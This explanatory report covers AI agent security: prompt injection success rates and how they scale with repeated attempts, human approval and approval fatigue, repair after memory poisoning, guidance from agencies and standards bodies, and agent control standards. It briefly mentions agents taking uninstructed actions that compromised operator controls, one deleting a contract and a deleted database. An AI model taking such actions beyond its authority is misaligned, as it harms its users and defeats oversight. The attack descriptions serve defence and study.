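Outside tests allow fairer comparisons because every model faces similar attacks. The Decoder reports that in a general prompt injection test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5 and 5.5% of the time against Opus 4.8. In an earlier public competition, 464 people made 272,000 attempts on 13 models, and 8,648 (3.2%) succeeded. Success rates ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro, and no model resisted every attack.

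### From one attempt to a hundred

A low success rate protects an agent only if the attacker has few attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent of each other, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, an attacker who tries 100 times has about a 63% chance of getting through at least once, since the chance that every attempt fails is 0.99^100, or about 37%.

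| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.77%, as for GPT-5.6 Sol | 32% | 98% | Almost certain |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | Almost certain |
| 0.21%, as for GPT-6 Astra | 2% | 19% | 88% |

The improvement from GPT-5.6 Sol to Astra is valuable by this measure. An attacker would need about 18 attempts for an even chance of success against Sol and about 330 against Astra. But an attacker who can send automated emails may be able to make 330 attempts with little effort.

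Real attempts are not independent, so the formula can be badly wrong. The Decoder reports that in another Gray Swan benchmark, strong attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. The formula predicts 38% for ten attempts and 99% for 100. The formula probably overestimates success because some situations are much harder to attack than others. Attackers succeed in most of the easy ones within the first few attempts, and further attempts on the hard ones achieve little.

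The formula can also give too low a result, because it assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success, whereas an adaptive attacker learns from failures. A good attack may also work on many targets. If an attacker sends one message to each of 10,000 people whose agents fail 0.21% of the time, the attack succeeds 21 times on average. That average holds even if the attempts aren't independent, but the actual number may vary widely if all the agents use the same model.

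The quality of the attacks matters as much as their number. Attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded in 0.5% of attempts in the public competition and 4.7% of single attempts in Gray Swan's benchmark. The competition counted every attempt, probably including many poor ones, while the benchmark used attacks that Gray Swan considered very strong.

The agent's task matters even more. VentureBeat reports that in a restricted coding environment, Claude Opus 4.6 withstood all 200 attack attempts without extra safeguards. When the model used a graphical interface, attackers succeeded 17.8% of the time with one attempt and 78.6% of the time with 200. Anthropic's safeguards reduced the 200-attempt rate to 57.1%. A buyer who knew only the coding result would have badly underestimated the risk of letting the same model operate a computer screen.

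Published success rates can be ambiguous even when the number of attempts is given. Digital Applied (2026), a consultancy's summary of the system card for Claude Fable 5, reports that adaptive attacks on coding agents had a success rate of 0.41% against Fable 5 and 2.09% against Opus 4.8, with 200 attempts per scenario. If 0.41% is the share of all attempts that succeeded, an attacker with 200 independent attempts would have about a 56% chance of succeeding at least once. If it is the share of scenarios in which any of the 200 attempts worked, the model is far safer.

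For jailbreaks that take several messages, OpenAI avoids this ambiguity by fixing the number of attempts and counting a success only if the model withstands them all. The same scoring method would work for injections. A company can also reduce the number of attempts an attacker gets, for example by blocking a sender after the first detected injection. This makes a detector that misses some attacks more useful, because the attacker loses an account each time it catches one.

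Better training has made the newest models harder to hijack, but it does not guarantee that they will resist every attack. The Decoder reports that OpenAI said in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

### Approval by a person

Many agents ask the user for permission before doing something risky. A person may notice that a payment is odd even if no rule forbids it. For agents that have all three abilities in Meta's Rule of Two, human approval is also one of the few safeguards that doesn't remove an ability.

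Truong-Le and colleagues point out that a user's approval doesn't keep malicious text out of the prompt. It prevents damage only if the user recognises that something is wrong. They warn that an agent may give a misleading reason for an action, or that a harmful task may consist of several steps that each look harmless. A user deciding whether to let the agent send a file may not remember what the agent read ten steps earlier.

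Users may also stop reading the requests, a problem known as approval fatigue. Suppose, for illustration, that an agent asks for permission 50 times a day and one request in 5,000 comes from an attack. On average, the user would see one malicious request every 100 days, after approving thousands of legitimate ones. Approving everything can become a habit because it almost never has bad consequences.

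Microsoft's warning that approval requests make people less vigilant is plausible, but there is little evidence on how often users of agents approve harmful actions as a result. This is one of the areas where Baek and colleagues found fewer tests. Anyone who claims that approval stops a given percentage of attacks should therefore explain where the number comes from.

Approval is especially weak when users have to work out what an attack looks like. VentureBeat reports that Willison has criticised asking users to watch for suspicious actions. Attacks in the public competition were supposed to leave no sign in the agent's final response, and participants still succeeded thousands of times, so reading the agent's summary afterwards is a poor substitute for seeing the action itself.

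Better-designed approval requests can help. If the harness displays the actual recipient and attachment, the user doesn't have to trust the model's description, which the attacker may have influenced. A company can also let fixed rules handle routine actions and ask a person only about rare or costly ones, such as a first payment to a new supplier. Users who see fewer requests have more reason to read each one. To test whether this reduces mistakes enough to justify the delay, a company could add harmless but clearly wrong requests and count how many its staff approve.

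### Repair after an attack

If no safeguard stops every attack, a company also has to know how to respond to one. Only 16 of the 452 safeguards that Truong-Le and colleagues counted (3.5%) are for use after an attack. Fourteen repair the damage, for example by deleting false memories, removing poisoned documents or returning to an earlier version of a software package. The other two support the wider response, which can include withdrawing stolen credentials and warning other people who may be affected.

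The small number partly reflects what researchers publish. Backups and new passwords are useful after many kinds of incident, so nobody needs to write a paper proposing them for agents. Replit recovered Jason Lemkin's deleted database with an ordinary rollback feature. The classification is also uncertain, because a log can help detect an attack in progress or reconstruct it afterwards, and Truong-Le and colleagues mention logging under both headings.

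Even so, agents can leave damage that ordinary backups don't repair well. Yang and colleagues saw agents create further entries from a false memory, and deleting the original would leave those in place. Restoring the whole memory to an earlier date would remove them, but also everything useful the agent had stored since. The owner would first need to know when the attack began, which may be difficult if the malicious document disappeared from the prompt weeks ago.

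Restoring an agent's memory doesn't undo effects outside the agent, such as sent emails or payments, and a malicious skill may already be part of another team's workflow. Truong-Le and colleagues consider recovery especially relevant to memory attacks, malicious skills and backdoors, because their effects can continue after the first breach.

One measure Dehghantanha and Homayoun propose is time to contain, or how quickly a defender can bring an attack under control. A company could test this by planting a harmless false memory in an agent, letting the agent work for a week, and then asking the security team to find every record and message the false memory had affected. The company would measure how long the team took and how many altered records it missed.

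## Whether security practice is converging

Gartner and Forrester expect companies to settle on common ways of securing agents. That could mean experts giving the same advice, organisations taking the same precautions, or vendors making compatible products. By December 2026, experts agreed on most of the basic advice. There was little evidence of how many organisations followed it, and vendors were still building products on rival designs.

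### What the main advisers agree on

The most detailed advice comes from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners, who recommend more than 100 practices. They say each agent should have its own cryptographic identity, and services should refuse any agent that isn't in a registry of approved agents. An agent's credentials should expire when its job is complete, so that a thief has less time to use them. Agents should work in isolated areas where they cannot write to the logs, and a person should review any request to delete a log before it is carried out.

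The table compares this advice with advice from four other sources. OWASP's column covers its *Agent Control Standard (ACS)*, a specification for checking what agents do while they run. Forrester's covers AEGIS and the technologies Forrester matches to it. NIST's covers several projects, including NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). Since a September 2026 executive order, US agencies have used "super intelligence" for what they used to call AI.

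| Measure | Australian Signals Directorate and partners | OWASP | Forrester | Frontier Model Forum | NIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least privilege | Minimum access for each task, for a limited time | Left to each organisation's policy | Minimum access and minimum freedom to decide | Only the actions and resources a task needs | A general control exists; versions for agents are planned |
| Agent identity | A cryptographic identity for each agent | Optional signatures | A managed identity and a human owner | An open problem | Design tenets, October 2026 |
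| Isolation | Separate areas for high-risk agents | Outside the mandatory core | Isolation of agents that behave abnormally | Sandboxes, with limits on files and networks | Containment during training and tests |
| Tool vetting | An approved list of tools and versions | An optional inventory of components | Guardrails for tools and model dependencies | Directories of vetted tools, which users may extend | General supply chain controls |
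| Human approval | Before any high-impact action | An "ask" verdict must be available | Escalation of high-risk activity | Before high-stakes or irreversible actions | Not among the ten joint practices |
| Logging | All operations, including reasoning | A linked record of each session | Prompts, actions and reasoning | Audit logs where appropriate | Collection and retention of evidence |
| Recovery | Return to an earlier working version | Outside the mandatory core | Incident response | Reversibility, as a future aim | Stronger containment before a restart |

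The main shared practices are to limit what an agent can reach, isolate it from other systems, check its tools, record its actions and have a person approve the most consequential ones. Most of these come from older security work. Approaches to recovery vary the most, which is consistent with how few repair measures appear in Truong-Le and colleagues' catalogue.

The agreement is weaker evidence than five separate opinions would be, because the advisers rely on each other. NSA and CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, helped write both government documents. The six agencies refer readers to OWASP and NIST, the Frontier Model Forum cites both, and Forrester matches its controls to NIST's. The agreement also doesn't show that the advice works, because researchers have tested fewer than half of the links between safeguards and attacks in the catalogue.

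### Where the advice differs

The advisers disagree most about which tasks agents should be used for. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners say organisations should use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. They also suggest that an organisation may be better off dropping a low-value process than automating it. The Frontier Model Forum, whose members sell agents, accepts that skilled and risk-tolerant users may want to use agents for sensitive or high-stakes work.

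Companies that followed the agencies' limit strictly would give up many of the uses that make agents attractive, such as handling customers' accounts. The agencies don't seem to expect everyone to follow it, because they also explain how to control high-stakes actions, which they want several agents to agree on and a person to approve. For actions with moderate stakes, they consider agreement between agents enough. That could be a weak check if all the agents run on the same model, since one attack might work on all of them.

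The agencies insist that designers or operators, not the agent, should decide when an action needs a person's approval. Claude Code's auto mode, in which a model assesses the agent's actions, is hard to reconcile with a strict reading of that advice. The Frontier Model Forum, by contrast, asks whether approval requests create only an illusion of oversight when users click through them without reading.

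The agencies prescribe a solution to the problem of identity, which the Frontier Model Forum regards as open. The Forum points out that common login standards, such as OAuth 2.0, assume an application that behaves predictably and a single authenticated party. Suppose an employee asks an agent to arrange a trip, and the agent passes the booking to a second agent. A cryptographic key can prove to the airline which agent sent the request, but not that the employee wanted that flight at that price.

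Temporary permissions raise a practical problem too. The agencies want credentials to expire when a job ends. The Forum also considers this promising, but notes that people often want agents for recurring tasks, such as updating a calendar from the inbox every day. If the permission expired after each update, a person or software would have to renew it daily.

Companies also get little help in deciding what to do first. The agencies group their practices by stage of development but don't rank them. Forrester sorts the technologies it matches to AEGIS into those a company must have now, those it should have next, and those for specialised uses. It says clients too often buy a product before asking which control it satisfies.

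### NIST's unfinished work

NIST's standards are voluntary, but many organisations build their security programmes around them. Its work on agents was still at an early stage in late 2026. *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* is a project to adapt NIST's general catalogue of security controls to different kinds of AI. The planned overlays include one for single agents and one for groups of agents.

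When NIST published the concept paper in August 2025, it hoped to issue a first public draft early in the 2026 fiscal year, which began that October, and to cover one use case at a time. In January 2026 it released an annotated outline for predictive AI, meaning systems that forecast or classify. When NIST updated the project's page in October 2026, that outline was still the only overlay document available, and the two agent overlays remained proposals.

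A shared vocabulary is closer. In November, NIST (2026) released a draft taxonomy of attacks on AI systems and ways to reduce them. It focuses on agents and includes a new index of attacks on them. NIST wants the taxonomy to provide a common language for later standards, and is taking comments until 18 December. *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), the second instalment in a NIST series, came out in late October. ExecutiveGov reports that the priorities of NIST's wider AI Agent Standards Initiative are industry-led standards, open-source protocols, and research on security and identity.

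The ten practices from NIST, NSA and CISA are further along, though narrower. They mainly address organisations that train or test highly capable agents with little supervision, and may also apply to companies that deploy such agents. They cover what the three agencies call a control incident, in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise its operator's controls. The break-in at Hugging Face fits this definition. A stranger's email that hijacks an assistant does not, because the attacker instructed the assistant's actions.

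One of the practices is to verify and strengthen containment before letting agents resume work. It applies to situations such as OpenAI's restart of its tests after the July outage, days before its agents reached Hugging Face. The three agencies also want organisations to tell affected parties and the government, and to share information publicly. They say their advice builds on existing cybersecurity practice but that agents raise new considerations. The six agencies and the Frontier Model Forum take a similar position, which suggests that the dispute over whether agents need a new discipline has little effect on the advice.

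### Two standards called ACS

Advice to check an agent's actions is easier to follow if every agent can be checked in the same way. According to Microsoft, teams scatter their rules across prompts, application code, classifiers and the features of each framework. A company that uses three frameworks may have to write the same rule three times.

Two groups proposed remedies within a week of each other in 2026, both abbreviated ACS. The security vendor Zenity launched the Agent Control Standard on 27 May, and it has since become part of OWASP's project on generative AI security. Microsoft released its Agent Control Specification on 2 June.

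In both designs, the agent's harness pauses at fixed points until a separate program determines whether it may continue. If the email assistant proposes to forward private mail, the harness submits the recipient and the text to that program before sending anything. The program applies the company's policy and returns a decision, which the harness has to carry out. Microsoft demonstrates this with an email agent that may not write to outsiders. One file specifies where the rule applies, and programs written in two different programming languages use that file and produce the same refusal.

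| | OWASP's Agent Control Standard | Microsoft's Agent Control Specification |
|---|---|---|
| Main product | A message format between an agent and its guardian | A portable file saying where and how policies apply |
| Points of inspection | 16, of which at least six are mandatory | Eight |
| Verdicts | Allow, deny, modify, ask, defer | Allow, warn, deny, escalate |
| Separate checks on memory | Yes, but optional | No |

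An adapter could probably translate the common cases between the two. Both have a point just before a tool call and another just after it, "ask" and "escalate" appear to serve similar purposes, and Microsoft's version can redact text as well as block it. "Defer" and "warn" would be harder to translate because they have no obvious counterparts.

Under the May 2026 text of version 0.1.0 of the Agent Control Standard, a product has to do little to conform. The mandatory core covers the start and end of a session, the incoming request, each tool call and its result, and the agent's response. It also requires a record in which each entry is mathematically linked to the one before, so that altering an old entry breaks the chain. But the chain only has to protect details about each step, and protecting the content of the requests is optional.

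Other optional parts include an inventory of the agent's models and tools, and labels recording where data came from. A company needs these labels to enforce rules like those of CaMeL or FIDES. The standard also recommends checking what an agent stores in memory where the harness can observe it, but doesn't require this, so a conforming product may have no specific defense against memory poisoning. Pillar Security, a vendor that contributed to the standard, describes the small core as an advantage because a simple coding tool can adopt it quickly.

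Neither version determines what the policy should be, so a guardian that approved nearly every request could apparently meet OWASP's core requirements. But the standards could let a company write a good rule once and apply it to many agents.

### What organisations have adopted

Figures on what organisations do in practice are scarce, and the most concrete ones are about MCP servers. *Runtime Security for AI Agents* (He, Place and Ram) reports that 53% of publicly available servers rely on static secrets, such as passwords or keys written into their code or configuration. Only 8.5% use OAuth, which can give an agent limited and temporary access without revealing the user's password.

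If those numbers are right, most public servers don't follow one of the least controversial recommendations in the guidance. The numbers don't show that most companies ignore it, because a count of public servers gives an abandoned hobby project the same weight as a server that thousands of companies use. He and colleagues conclude that the vast majority depend on insecure practices, but some of the servers outside both groups may not need credentials. He and colleagues also report the figures second-hand.

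Their report also says that tool poisoning succeeds 72.8% of the time in benchmark testing, but that was Wang and colleagues' figure for the most vulnerable model, about twice the average across the models they tested.

A survey of security chiefs might not be much better, because they may not know about all the agents in their companies. He and colleagues divide these agents into three groups. Engineers build some, which gives the security team the most control but can produce hundreds of agents in different places. Employees build others on platforms such as Microsoft Copilot Studio, often with their own credentials. Anyone who uses such an agent then acts with its creator's access, an example of Hardy's confused deputy. The rest are tools such as Claude Code that run on employees' computers, where they may keep secrets in unprotected files and connect to servers the company doesn't know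 about.

In *The Hard(er) Challenge in Agent Governance Is Authorization*, Futurum Group analyst Montenegro (2026) expects programmes for governing agents to spread rapidly by the end of 2027. Montenegro warns that auditors can verify documents and numbers of registered agents but can't easily tell whether an agent's permissions are appropriate. A company with good paperwork but weak safeguards may therefore look as secure as one with good safeguards until something goes wrong.

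Inspecting a random sample of agents in many organisations would give better evidence. An inspector could record how many agents have their own identity, how many use credentials that expire, and how many can reach data they don't need. Repeating the count a year later would show whether practice was converging. Vendors that manage agents already hold some of this information, but their customers are probably more careful than average.

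### Gateways against direct integration

Companies that buy protection for their agents have to choose where to put it. A gateway routes all traffic between agents and tools through one checkpoint, which can add credentials, apply rules and block requests. The alternative is to connect the security product directly to the systems an agent uses, which gives the product more information about what the agent is doing and why.

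He and colleagues find that gateways and directly integrated products each lack capabilities that the other has. A gateway could stop the email assistant from writing to an unknown address. But it inspects only requests and responses, so it might not detect that the assistant had just read a confidential report and was about to summarise it for an approved contact. A directly integrated product might detect the connection but have no way to block the message. He and colleagues recommend using both, which means buying, configuring and maintaining both. Agents on employees' computers often bypass corporate gateways altogether.

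Vendors also differ over whether to judge an agent's intent. Every vendor that He and colleagues examined offers fixed rules about what an agent may access. Some add records of normal behaviour, so that a sudden attempt to read thousands of files raises an alarm. A smaller group also judges, at each request, whether the action suits the agent's purpose. Their products may pause an agent whose behaviour grows steadily more suspicious, even if no single action broke a rule.

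He and colleagues give the example of an agent that is told to retrieve one customer record but has technical permission to export all of them. A product that judges intent could refuse the export, and so could a fixed rule that limits the number of records per request, if someone had thought to write it. Judging intent is more useful when nobody foresaw the problem, but it can block legitimate work, or miss an attack while the company believes it is protected. For that reason, He and colleagues accept that some vendors deliberately keep to fixed rules. These products converge most clearly in their use of fixed rules, which all of them have and which are their most traditional part.

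### Gartner's six approaches to guardian agents

Gartner's guide to guardian agents lists six ways to deliver and connect them. Orchid Security, which sells identity products and so has a commercial interest in which approach wins, describes the trade-offs in The Hacker News.

| Approach | How it supervises agents | Main weakness, according to Orchid |
|---|---|---|
| Standalone oversight platform | Collects logs and events in one place | Often observes without intervening |
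| AI or MCP gateway | Sends agents' traffic through a checkpoint | Fails when teams or agents bypass it |
| Embedded module | Runs inside an agent platform or next to the model | Usually covers only that platform |
| Orchestration extension | Adds controls to the software that coordinates agents | Useless if agents don't share that software |
| Hybrid of edge and cloud | Splits the work between local devices and central analysis | Hard to implement well |
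| Coordination mechanisms | Connects products through standards and interfaces | Standards are still immature |

These six can be used together. A company could send its traffic through a gateway, run modules inside its agents and collect the logs on a separate platform. The coordination mechanisms would then have to make those parts work together, as the two versions of ACS are meant to do.

Forrester divides the same market differently, so the same product may appear under different headings in the two firms' research. Forrester's category "AI runtime security" covers products that may run in a gateway, inside an application or as a plug-in, and therefore spans several of Gartner's approaches. Forrester says the category also overlaps with three others, including data loss prevention for AI.

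### Acquisitions and the incentives of large platforms

Kevin He and colleagues say the market is fragmenting and that no single vendor solves the whole problem. He invests in cybersecurity companies for a venture capital firm, and the conclusion suits an investor because a fragmented market has more openings for new companies. It is also plausible, since Gartner and Montenegro describe a similarly unsettled market, though Montenegro's firm, Futurum, also works with technology vendors.

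Meanwhile, large security companies are buying smaller ones. Montenegro reports that Palo Alto Networks completed its purchase of CyberArk, an identity security company, for about $25 billion in February 2026. In March, Delinea completed its purchase of StrongDM, whose software grants access at the moment someone needs it. CrowdStrike agreed to buy SGNL for a similar purpose. The buyers mention agents as one reason for these deals, but the smaller companies also protect human users, so the prices are weak evidence of the value of agent security.

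Acquisitions don't necessarily produce common practice, because a large company can sell several incompatible products under one name. Many small companies can also follow one standard without merging. Acquisitions would do more to make practice converge if they led customers to manage agents with the same identity tools they use for employees, an approach implied by the six agencies' advice to use existing frameworks.

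Montenegro argues that the market will converge on some functions and stay divided on others. Methods for proving which agent is making a request are becoming more standard. Amazon's agent platform accepts identities from Microsoft's Entra ID, for example, and the main cloud companies support SPIFFE, an open standard for identifying software. These arrangements help every company's customers. But each cloud company wants to keep the catalogue of agents, the rules about their use and the record of their actions on its own platform, because customers who depend on those are less likely to leave. Two standards, both called ACS, arrived within six days of each other, which Montenegro regards as evidence of that division.

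This account of the incentives is reasonable, but it doesn't fully explain Microsoft's specification, which is open source, meant to work with competing frameworks, and endorsed by CrewAI. Montenegro's test is whether major agent frameworks build in support for the Agent Control Standard within 12 months. As of June, none of LangGraph, AutoGen and Anthropic's agent toolkit had done so. The 12 months aren't over, and OWASP's adoption of the standard may reassure companies that didn't want to depend on Zenity.

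Montenegro thinks regulation is the most likely way to overcome these incentives, and claims that compliance rules drove adoption of the login standards SAML and OAuth. That claim is hard to reconcile with the argument that login standards spread because nobody loses by sharing them. If agent security does need regulatory pressure, NIST may indirectly provide some of it. The law firm Pillsbury suggests that NIST's initiative could later influence what buyers demand of vendors and what supervisors expect in regulated industries.

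Even a universal standard would leave what Montenegro calls an accountability gap, because a person approves a goal and the agent works out the actions. Suppose someone asks an agent to tidy a mailbox and it deletes a contract. The log can show the deletion and perhaps the reasoning behind it, but not whether the person authorised that deletion, because nobody recorded a decision about it. Montenegro therefore advises companies to treat unsupervised agent activity as shops treat theft, as a loss they can keep reducing but shouldn't expect to eliminate.

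### How long the fix for SQL injection took

The venture investor Inovia predicts that an industry will develop to secure agents, as one did for earlier platforms. SQL injection is a good test of that comparison because it resembles prompt injection and has a reliable fix.

The security researcher Jeff Forristal described SQL injection in the hacker magazine Phrack in December 1998. Some programmers already had access to the fix, parameterised queries, which Java's standard database interface had offered since 1997. PHP, a language behind many early websites, didn't support them in its main interface to MySQL databases until 2004. Its developers removed the older interface, which lacked them, in 2015.

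The attacks continued even then. In 2023, criminals used an SQL injection flaw in MOVEit, a file-transfer product, to steal data from thousands of organisations. In March 2024, CISA and the FBI were still urging software makers to eliminate such flaws. For a quarter of a century, then, programmers had a well-understood and nearly complete defence that some of them did not use.

Three things made a standard fix for SQL injection possible. SQL has a strict grammar, so a database can work out what a command means before it receives a visitor's text. Programmers reach databases through a few shared interfaces, so one improvement could help many websites. Reviewers can search a program for commands built by pasting in text and replace them one at a time.

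Developers could realistically settle on common practices for agents' tool permissions and credentials. A tool call has a name and a fixed set of inputs, so software can check it against a rule. A scanner can find a password in a configuration file. A few frameworks and MCP's main developer kits could give most agents safer defaults. Common practices could also arrive faster than they did for websites, because companies such as Microsoft can update a hosted agent for every customer at once.

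The model itself has no equivalent of the parameterised query, which gave web developers a way to prevent SQL injection. Companies could agree to use filters, better training and human approval, but these would only reduce the number of successful attacks.
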